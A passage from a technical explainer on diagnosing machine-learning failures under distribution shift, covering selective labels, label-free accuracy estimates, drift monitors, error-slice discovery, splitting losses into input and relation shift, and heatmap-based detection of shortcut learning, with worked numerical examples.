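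The same gap can hide a failure. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 applicants would repay. In its first year, a model accepts 700 applicants, of whom 665 repay. In its second year, it accepts 500, of whom 475 repay. The bank sees a repayment rate of 95% both times. But the model now rejects 325 applicants who would have repaid, up from 135, and its accuracy over all applicants has fallen from 83% to 65%.

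The most direct remedy is for a lender to accept a small random share of the applicants its model would reject and bear the cost of the extra defaults. Courts can hardly do the same with bail. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes research that instead used differences between judges. If courts assign cases almost at random, lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have held, and those cases supply some of the missing outcomes. There are still no outcomes for defendants whom every judge would hold.

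Lenders often estimate the missing outcomes, a practice known in the industry as "reject inference" (*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, 2021). *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) corrects for missing outcomes and input shift together. On hospital records, its estimates were closer to the true error than those of methods that handled only one. The method assumes that recorded information determined which outcomes became visible. The correction could be wrong if, for example, a loan officer relied on an unrecorded impression from a conversation.

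### Estimating accuracy without labels

Most classifiers give a confidence with each answer, and a team can average these over recent cases to estimate accuracy. The estimate tends to be too high because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) write in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that when some classes are rare, models are often too confident about the common classes and not confident enough about the rare ones. A single correction for all classes can make the average right while leaving the estimate for a rare disease badly wrong, so they adjust each class separately.

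Average thresholded confidence, a method from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, needs only the ranking of cases by confidence. Let $s(X)$ be the model's confidence on a case. On labelled old data, the method finds the threshold $t$ for which the share of cases below it equals the error rate. It then uses the same threshold on unlabelled new data:

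$$\Pr_P[s(X) < t] = R_P(f), \qquad \hat{R}_Q(f) = \Pr_Q[s(X) < t]$$

If a model gets 50 of 1,000 old cases wrong, the threshold $t$ lies just above the 50th-lowest confidence. If the model's confidence is below $t$ on 200 of 1,000 new cases, the estimated accuracy is 80%. On newly collected versions of ImageNet, one form of the method missed the true accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 points when average confidence was used as the estimate. The method did much worse when the new pictures showed kinds of object that were not in the training data, with average errors of 6.6 to 18.3 points across four datasets.

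Garg and colleagues also prove that the method can handle some shortcuts. They use a simple task from Nagarajan and colleagues, in which a classifier relies on both a reliable feature and a shortcut. All the mistakes occur where the two conflict, and the classifier has low confidence in those same cases. If conflicts become three times as common, mistakes and low-confidence cases both triple, so the estimate stays accurate.

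The proof requires the classifier to give some weight to the reliable feature. The factory's background model gives that feature no weight and is 95% confident about every part. At a plant with only dark tables, where 2% of parts are defective, it would still be 95% confident but right only 2% of the time. So label-free estimates are least trustworthy for a model that depends entirely on a shortcut.

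Another approach compares models with each other. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measure agreement, the share of cases on which two models give the same answer, which requires no labels. Where accuracy on old and new data follows the rising line that Miller and colleagues found, agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same line. A team can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy:

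$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new data}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on old data}) + b$$

Applying $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, straightens the line. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set of small photographs, fitting the line to agreement gave a slope of $a = 0.857$ and an intercept of $b = -0.205$. For a network with 95% accuracy on the original test set, this line predicts 88.6% on the new one, while the line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

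Where the line held, the average error was at most 2 points. The line did not hold for Camelyon17, the tissue slides from several hospitals, or iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs. The agreement line was also weak in both datasets, so a team could have seen that it should not trust the estimate. A team may not always get that warning. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes research that re-sorted pictures by how blue they were, which in theory breaks the link between agreement and accuracy. Models that share a shortcut can also agree on the same wrong answers.

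Any method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data must rely on assumptions. Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, such data determine the accuracy only if the assumptions already determine how the correct answer depends on the input.

For example, suppose a model calls a part defective if it has a dark mark. In development, half the parts are defective, and marks appear on 90% of defective parts and 30% of good ones, so the model is 80% accurate. At a new plant, 36% of parts have marks. If marked and unmarked parts are each as likely to be defective as before (75% and 12.5%), accuracy is 83%. But 36% of parts would also have marks if only 10% were defective and marks still appeared on 90% of defective parts and 30% of good ones. Accuracy would then be 72%. The photographs are the same in both cases, so an accuracy estimate based only on them must be wrong in at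 least one.

### Alarms for changed inputs

Many monitoring systems raise an alarm when recent inputs differ statistically from older ones, but such an alarm does not prove that the model is failing. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on blurred digits, digits with a zigzag drawn across them and digits shifted from their original position. Only the shift consistently pushed the error rate past their limit, although to a person it looks like the least harmful change.

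A model can also fail without any alarm. *Available Guardrails* (2026) notes that comparing inputs gives no useful signal when only the correct answers change, for example if everything once labeled "cat" should now be labeled "dog". With a hidden bias, whether a monitoring system raises an alarm depends largely on which older data it uses for comparison. If it compares each month with the first month of deployment, it may raise no alarm for years, because the model was already failing in that first month.

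Newer monitors are designed to ignore harmless changes. D3M, a method by Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, samples many variants of the model's last layer and records the highest rate at which any variant disagrees with the original model. It does this on many batches of old data to establish what is normal, then raises an alarm when disagreement on a new batch is unusually high. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to models that take a table of labelled examples as input and need no retraining for each task. Across 14 datasets, their monitor matched or beat existing methods on harmful shifts and raised far fewer false alarms on harmless ones. They also prove that its signal is reliable when the shift is severe enough, but none of the ten datasets they checked met that condition.

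Monitors based on disagreement share a weakness with the agreement line. If all the variants of a model use a dark table as a sign of a defect, their predictions will also agree at the new plant, and the monitor may not raise an alarm.

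## How can the team find which cases the model gets wrong?

Once a team knows a failure is real, it can look for slices of the data where the errors are concentrated. It can also estimate how much of the drop in performance comes from an input shift and how much from a relation shift, since the two need different fixes.

### Slices from recorded attributes

The easiest groups of cases to check are those the records already define, such as by site, device or date. The team can calculate the error rate for each group and look for rates that stand out.

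A team that checks many slices will find some that look bad only by chance. Eight sites, five cameras and twelve months make 480 combinations. At a 5% significance level, about 24 of them would look worse than average even if the model worked equally well everywhere. Dividing the level by 480 keeps the chance of any false find below 5%, but hardly any small slice can then reach significance, and with 5,000 labelled cases the average combination contains only about ten. Starting with the 25 individual sites, cameras and months usually works better, with the team searching half of the cases and retesting only the suspicious slices on the other half. If the search produced 24 false finds, about one would survive the retest.

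Records also leave things out. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical images, warns that developers' metadata does not always match the failures that matter to patients. The factory's records, for example, have no column for "dark table".

### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification" in medicine, in their paper *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It means that a class contains unrecognised subsets on which a model may do much worse than it does overall. The researchers tried three ways of finding such subsets.

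One way to find these cases is to have an expert list the subsets in advance and label them in the test set. For example, a model for hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. This approach depends on the expert thinking of the right subsets.

Another method was to look through the model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on the NIH chest X-rays and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. Zech and colleagues had warned that drains could become a shortcut for models. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. Positive predictive value was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, the overall AUROC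 mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, for whom it would have been most useful because an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

The third way was to group similar test images automatically. The researchers took the list of numbers the network computed for each image just before its final output, and applied a standard clustering method to these lists. They then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Among the collapsed lungs, 17% of the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% of the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. The same method failed on X-rays of limbs. The model was much better at spotting metal implants (AUROC 0.98) than worn joints (0.76), but the share of each was nearly the same in both clusters.

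### Domino, step by step

Later methods use the model's errors to form the clusters. Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) needs labelled cases and the model's predictions on them, but no access to the inside of the model.

Domino starts by turning each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cases. It uses networks such as CLIP, which place pictures and phrases in the same space, so the embedding of a dog photograph is close to the embedding of the words "a dog".

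Next, it sorts the cases into slices. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of case $i$, $y_i$ its label and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's prediction. Each slice $j$ has a share $\pi_j$ of the cases, a typical region of the embedding space, and typical frequencies of labels and predictions. Domino chooses these to maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j \pi_j \, p_j(z_i)\, p_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\, p_j(\hat{y}_i)^{\gamma}$$

where $p_j$ is the probability (for embeddings, the density) within slice $j$. The procedure alternates between estimating which slice each case belongs to and updating the slices to fit their members.

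The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the errors count relative to appearance. For example, the model calls a good part defective, and the part could belong to either of two equally large slices of good parts, A and B. Its photograph fits A four times as well as B, but the model calls 10% of A and 90% of B defective. With $\gamma = 0$, only appearance counts, and the part has a 20% chance of belonging to B. With $\gamma = 1$, the odds for B are $(0.9/0.1)/4 = 2.25$, a 69% chance. With $\gamma = 2$, the chance is 95%. At low values of $\gamma$, the parts in each slice look alike, but few of them may be errors. Raising $\gamma$ gives slices full of errors that may have nothing else in common.

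Finally, Domino describes each slice in words. It averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. For a slice of good parts on dark tables, this removes what all good parts share and should leave something close to "dark table". Domino then searches a prepared list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the result.

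Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with a known weak slice, which they created either by building a dataset that would produce one or by simulating the model's errors. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

The settings most relevant to hidden bias are those where a shortcut predicts the label. In these settings, on everyday photographs, Domino's clustering did worse than a naive baseline that only sorted the cases by label and prediction. The factory example suggests why. In a test set of 1,000 defective and 1,000 good parts, the background model misses the 50 defective parts on the light conveyor and wrongly flags the 50 good parts on the dark table. Each kind of mistake matches one slice, so a team could find both slices by separating the missed defects from the false alarms.

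Neither approach works if the data contains no exceptions. If every defective part had been on the dark table and every good part on the light conveyor, the background model would have made no mistakes on the old test set, leaving nothing to cluster. A team should therefore run the search on labelled cases from deployment. Even then, finding nothing does not prove that the model is safe. *The Spotlight* (2021), which presents a similar method, says its method can show that a systematic error exists but cannot prove that a model has none.

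### Do people draw the right conclusions?

Once a method has grouped pictures into a slice, a person still has to say what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people get this right in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and gave 15 computer science students sets of 20 pictures. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's mistakes. For each set, the students described a group of pictures on which they thought the model did badly.

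The researchers then collected other pictures that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that kind of object in general. They found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the pictures | Correct hypotheses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |
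| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Random mistakes | 35% | 6.7 points |

Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong, and a company that acted on a wrong one might spend months photographing stop signs in snow for no benefit.

Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when most of the pictures in a slice matched the student's description. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all the slices from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the methods search for errors. Suppose a model misses 10% of stop signs, with or without snow. It would miss about 50 of the signs in 500 snowy photographs, and a slice made of 20 of those misses would look like overwhelming evidence that snow is the problem.

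Three students described each slice. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from the two methods. For one slice, for example, they all wrote that the model did badly on broccoli on pizza. For 30% of slices, they gave three different descriptions. The students were not experts in the subject of the pictures. Everyday photographs hardly require expertise, but a radiologist might do better or worse with X-rays. A team should treat a description as a guess and test it on fresh cases that match it, including ones the model got right.

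Some newer methods include this check. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose where an image model might fail, finds matching objects with a vision-language model, and tests statistically whether errors are more common there. But researchers still mostly compare methods by how well they recover slices known in advance. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, scores methods partly by how many of the ten most typical cases in a proposed slice belong to the true slice. A method could do well on that measure and still lead people to the wrong description of the slice.

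### When the team already suspects a cue

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) points out that slice discovery can identify the cases at risk without showing which cue the model uses on them. The paper's method starts from a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. It compares heatmaps from three models: the one under investigation, one trained to predict the attribute, and one trained for the original task on balanced data. If the first two emphasise the same parts of a picture in a way the third does not explain, those parts may hold the shortcut. The method then groups pictures with similar patterns, because one dataset can contain several shortcuts in different places.

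The researchers planted a strong bias in each of five image collections. They estimated each group's error rate on half of the test pictures and used those rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of pictures contained far more than 20% of the errors.

A team that knows the attribute could also find risky cases directly, by comparing error rates for each combination of label and attribute. The groups also show where in the image the shortcut evidence lies. In chest X-rays where the researchers had deliberately correlated fluid around the lungs with the patient's sex, that evidence lay around the breast shadow and in other areas outside the lungs. It is still unknown whether the method works as well on biases that nobody planted.

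### Splitting the drop by kind of shift

Slices show where the errors are. Cai and colleagues split the total rise in loss into parts to estimate how much each kind of shift contributes. Let $r_P(x)$ be the model's average loss on development cases with input $x$, and $r_Q(x)$ its average loss on deployment cases with the same input. If $r_Q(x)$ is higher than $r_P(x)$, the relation between input and answer has changed.

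To isolate that change, one has to hold the mix of inputs fixed. Cai and colleagues do this with a shared distribution of inputs, $S$, which covers only inputs found under both $P$ and $Q$. Adding and subtracting the average losses over $S$ gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P] ={}& \big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P]\big) \\
&+ \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q - r_P] \\
&+ \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]\big)
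\end{aligned}$$

The top and bottom lines measure input shift, and the middle line measures relation shift. The top line changes the mix of cases from $P$ to $S$ under the old relation. It is large when deployment has more of the familiar cases that were always hard. The middle line changes the relation and keeps the mix at $S$. The bottom line changes the mix from $S$ to $Q$ under the new relation. It is large when the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in development.

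Suppose there are two slices, easy parts and worn parts. In development, 90% of parts are easy, with an error rate of 5%, and 10% are worn, with an error rate of 20%. In deployment, 60% are easy, still with 5% errors, and 40% are worn, now with 40% errors. The overall error rates are

$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 20 = 6.5\%, \qquad 0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 40 = 19\%$$

Let $S$ be 80% easy and 20% worn. Over $S$, the error rate is $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 20 = 8\%$ with the old relation and $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 40 = 12\%$ with the new one. Of the 12.5-point rise, 1.5 points come from input shift (6.5% to 8%), 4 from relation shift (8% to 12%) and 7 more from input shift (12% to 19%).

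### The choice of S

Nothing in the data makes 80/20 the right mix. If worn parts make up a share $s$ of $S$, the relation shift is $20s$ points. Cai and colleagues make $S$ proportional to $pq/(p+q)$ by default, where $p$ and $q$ are how common an input is under $P$ and $Q$. They also mention making it proportional to the smaller of $p$ and $q$, or to $p+q$ wherever neither is too small compared with the other.

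| Choice of $S$ | Worn parts in $S$ | Input shift, $P$ to $S$ | Relation shift | Input shift, $S$ to $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as $P$ | 10% | 0 | 2 | 10.5 |
| Smaller of $p$ and $q$ | 14% | 0.6 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| $pq/(p+q)$ | 18% | 1.2 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| 80/20 | 20% | 1.5 | 4 | 7 |
| $p+q$ | 25% | 2.25 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Same as $Q$ | 40% | 4.5 | 8 | 0 |

Relation shift accounts for 16% of the rise in the top row and 64% in the bottom one, although the model, the parts and the errors are the same. The split is ambiguous because the two changes interact, with errors on worn parts doubling while worn parts became four times as common. Cai and colleagues report that in practice their conclusions did not depend much on the choice of $S$. A team can check this by computing the split with more than one $S$, and should not rely on the conclusion if it reverses.

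No one can collect cases from $S$ directly, so the team reweights the cases it has. It trains a second classifier to predict from the input whether a case came from development or deployment. With equal numbers from each, a development case is weighted in proportion to the classifier's probability that it came from deployment. In the example, this is $0.6/1.5 = 0.4$ for an easy part and $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ for a worn one. Counting each worn part twice as heavily as each easy one turns the 90/10 mix into 82/18, the default $S$. Deployment cases are weighted by the probability of development instead. The team needs labels from both places, but measuring the error rates takes fewer labels than training a new model.

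Cai and colleagues tested whether the split points to the right repair by applying it to models whose problems they already knew. The employment model from West Virginia did badly in Maryland because they had withheld data on people's education, which differs between the states. The method attributed much of the drop in accuracy to relation shift, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, and the method attributed most of the drop to unfamiliar inputs. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented, more of the drop came from familiar but harder cases, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

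They also used the method to explain why a repair had failed. The repair, DANN, trains a network so that its internal features look the same in old and new data. On satellite images, it reduced the loss from input shift in those features, as intended, but increased the loss from relation shift, so the model did no better overall. Making the features more alike had apparently caused the same features to go with different labels in the two sets of images.

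### Which kind of shift is more common?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this split to tables of census and traffic data, in a collection of tests called WhyShift. They looked at 169 pairs of places or times between which a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy. In 87.2% of the pairs, relation shift accounted for more than half of the loss. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of 80% for pairs in which relation shift was the main cause.)

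The table shows the seven cases that the researchers examined most closely. The last column gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in models' new accuracy that their old accuracy explains in a linear fit.

| Task and shift | Accuracy lost | Due to relation shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
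| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health cover, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health cover, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on new data rises linearly with accuracy on old data, but this pattern was clear only in the two cases dominated by input shift, one of which the researchers had constructed. When relation shift dominates, good scores on old data are little help in predicting which model will do best in the new place.

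Liu and colleagues think relation shift is common in tables because tables leave out factors that affect the outcome. Two people with the same recorded age, job and education can have very different chances of a high income if one lives in California and the other in Puerto Rico. A photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so its correct label seldom depends on where it was taken. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) draws the same contrast between tables and images.

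The 87.2% figure covers only pairs with large losses, drawn from five datasets, and depends on the choice of $S$, so it should not be read as a general rate. Most of the shifts in the collection are between places, and the one change over time in the table was mostly input shift. Still, when a model trained on tabular data fails at a new site, it is reasonable for the team to suspect a missing variable first.

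In the Puerto Rico case, adding data on how well people speak English cut the loss from 10.3 points to 2.1. Language may have stood in for other differences between the two economies. Liu and colleagues present the case as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

They also combined the search for slices with the split by kind of shift. They weighted each place's data to resemble $S$, trained one model on each, and fitted a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagreed. For California and Puerto Rico, the tree identified college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. A team could concentrate its labelling on such a group instead of sampling everyone.

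*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) turns this combination into a formal test called SHIFT. It first checks whether an input shift or a relation shift has caused a large drop in any subgroup, then looks for a small set of variables that could explain the drop. The analyst has to choose beforehand the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop worth finding. SHIFT's basic split has only two parts and is equivalent to setting $S$ equal to $Q$, which works only if every kind of input met in deployment also occurs in the development data. In the worn-parts example, that choice would attribute 8 of the 12.5 points to relation shift, compared with 3.6 under the default of Cai and colleagues, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

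## How can the team find the cause?

The cases in a failing slice usually share several features. If a factory's model misses defects on the light-coloured conveyor, the colour may be the reason, but that conveyor may also have its own lamp and camera and carry parts from a different supplier. To find out which feature matters, the team can map the areas of an image that the model responds to, or change one feature and see whether the output changes. It can also look for the training examples behind a mistake, or retrain the model on data without the suspected cue.

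### Making a heatmap

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a common way to make heatmaps. A neural network works in layers, and each neuron adds up contributions from the layer before it. LRP starts with the output score and passes it back through the layers, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution. If $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributed to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, then the relevance of neuron $i$ is

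$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

At the end every pixel has a relevance, and the relevances add up to the score. For example, suppose the score for "defective" is 6, with 4 from neuron A and 2 from neuron B. Three quarters of A's input came from the table and one quarter from a scratch, and for B the shares are reversed. The table's pixels then get 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 in total, and the scratch's pixels get 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

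*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used LRP to compare two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were very accurate. When the neural network recognised a horse, its heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The heatmaps of the Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model, highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a small tag there naming the source of the picture, and nobody had noticed that these tags appeared mainly on photographs of horses. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher classifier's score for "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

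To find this, someone had to look at heatmaps for photographs with the tag. Only a fifth of the horse photographs had one, so a person who checked just a few heatmaps could easily have concluded that the model was sound.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore built SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole dataset into groups. It makes a heatmap for every picture in a class, shrinks them all to the same small size and measures how similar each pair is. One common measure, for heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$, is

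$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical heatmaps and close to 0 for very different ones. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. SpRAy puts these similarities in a matrix $S$, puts the sum of each row on the diagonal of a second matrix $D$, and computes the eigenvalues of $I - D^{-1}S$. The number of eigenvalues near zero is the number of clearly separate groups. With four heatmaps that form two identical pairs, and no similarity between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The jump after the second one indicates two groups. A standard clustering method then assigns each picture to a group, and a person looks at what the groups have in common.

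SpRAy divided the Fisher classifier's horse pictures into four groups. The heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two, they highlighted the source tag, one group containing upright pictures and the other wide ones.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked like the better model. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software filled in the missing borders. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to identify aeroplanes. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut. When they changed the method of padding, the network's output for aeroplanes changed strongly.

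The method works best when a model uses different cues on different pictures. If the factory's background model responds to the background in every photograph, all its heatmaps may form one group, and the person must recognise that the whole group is wrong. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that SpRAy also struggles with complex cues and with very rare exceptions. In the study's training sets of 800 pictures, only about eight showed any given combination that broke the pattern.

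### What a heatmap leaves open

A heatmap shows where a cue is, but not what it is. If the heatmap highlights the table, the model may be responding to its colour, texture or edge. The frequency analysis of the D2Neighbors inspection model avoided this problem by showing that the model was responding to fine noise in the background. Cues that cover the whole picture, such as a colour cast, are especially hard to recognise on a heatmap.

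*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of making heatmaps and found that none was best on every measure. With plain LRP, small changes in the picture can produce large changes in the heatmap when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, if one pixel contributes 10 to a neuron and another contributes −9, the sum is 1, so a relevance of 1 splits into 10 and −9.

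The cause is easier to find in factory inspection, because people can mark the pixels where each defect is. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) compares such markings with heatmaps for three types of detector on the MVTec-AD dataset. On toothbrushes, one detector had an AUROC of 0.964, but the similarity between its heatmaps and the marked defects was only about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On zippers, the same detector responded mostly to the border between the fabric and the white background, although the defect was an opening in the zipper.

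A low similarity can be misleading, though. The measure was the cosine between the two pictures, which is $\sqrt{f}$ if the heatmap evenly covers a fraction $f$ of the defect and nothing else. A detector that responded evenly to 4% of a defect's pixels and to nothing else would therefore also score 0.20, even though its whole response was inside the defect. The team has to check the pictures as well as the score.

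The paper attributes these errors mainly to the design of the detectors. For example, one type in effect measures how far a picture is from the average good picture, so normal wood grain can affect the result more than a small hole does. A wrong heatmap therefore doesn't prove that the data has a hidden bias.

### Can heatmaps reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

The horse tag suggests that the team can find the cause. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class in each set. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to other pictures made it switch to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if no cue did so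 more than 10% of the time.

They then scored how similar the resulting heatmaps were, from close to 0 for unrelated pictures to 1 for identical ones. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. The table gives the results for hand X-rays with the tag. The "ideal" heatmap highlights only the tag. Guided Backprop tends to produce sharper pictures than the other three methods.

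| Heatmaps compared | Three other methods | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Defective model on tagged X-rays, and the ideal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Defective model and normal model, both on untagged X-rays | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| Normal model on tagged X-rays, and the ideal | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that the methods could find the tag when the researchers knew to include it. The last row shows that the heatmaps also tended to give false alarms, highlighting the tag for a model that ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

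Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the middle row that heatmaps of ordinary pictures would not alert anyone to an unknown tag. This is convincing for Guided Backprop, because the two models' heatmaps looked much alike. For the other methods, the similarity was weak by the researchers' own rule, so the heatmaps differed. But a team investigating a failure seldom has a normal model to compare with, and a difference alone would not tell it to look for a tag.

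The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Defective models received a median rating of 4 when people saw no explanation, and 3 when they saw heatmaps but had no warning about shortcuts. The heatmaps therefore made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the models. Adding a warning did not lower the heatmap rating further, but it did lower the rating for TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user supplies through example pictures. With the warning, TCAV's median rating was 2, the only median low enough to count as a rejection.

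Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity scores were hard to interpret. In one test, made-up heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996 on the comparison in the middle row, and perfect heatmaps scored 0.991. They proposed training a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model behind it was defective. For each planted cue, they trained 100 defective and 100 normal models on simple computer-drawn shapes and kept 30 of each for the final test. On one of two image sets, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time when given heatmaps, even for pictures without the cue from classes the cue did not affect. People could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps. On the other set, it was right 72% to 83% of the time.

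So the heatmaps contained information about the shortcut that people could not see. But the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same defect, and a team that does not yet suspect a shortcut could not build such a training set. The reply corrects the measurement more than the practical conclusion. A heatmap can suggest a cue, especially a visible one that someone already has in mind, but a normal-looking heatmap does not rule out a shortcut.

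### Changing only the suspected cue

The team can test a cue directly by changing it, keeping everything else the same and watching the output, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), by Winkler and colleagues, applied this check to a skin cancer network trained on more than 120,000 images and approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. They also cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink.

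| Pictures | Specificity (95% interval) | False alarms among 107 moles | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 84.1% (76.0–89.8%) | 17 | 95.7% | 0.969 |
| Marked with ink | 45.8% (36.7–55.2%) | 58 | 100% | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 97.2% (92.1–99.0%) | 3 | 100% | 0.993 |

Specificity, the share of harmless moles that the model classifies as harmless, fell by 38 percentage points when the only intended difference was the ink. This is strong evidence that ink raises this network's melanoma score. AUROC fell much less, so most inked melanomas still scored above most inked moles.

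Comparing marked and unmarked pictures is a more reliable test of the ink's effect than using cropped pictures. If cropping had only removed the ink, specificity should have returned to about 84%, but it rose to 97%. Cropping must have also changed something else that affected specificity, perhaps by removing other distracting features around the mole or by making the mole larger in the picture.

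Edits can also mislead when they produce images unlike any the model was trained on. Li and colleagues warn that removing even unimportant pixels can then change the output a lot. A team can check for this by making edits of the same size elsewhere in the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did with random patches of their chest X-rays. Measurements from machines are harder to edit. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions a model of sheet-metal quality that relied on production speed instead of the force applied. If speed and force are linked in the machine, changing only one of them may produce a combination that never occurs.

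If editing a cue doesn't change the model's prediction, the team has evidence that the model doesn't rely on that cue, but it may still rely on a related one. In the chest X-rays studied by Zech and colleagues, for example, the metal tokens were only one of many clues to the hospital.

### Alzheimer's disease in the silent parts of a recording

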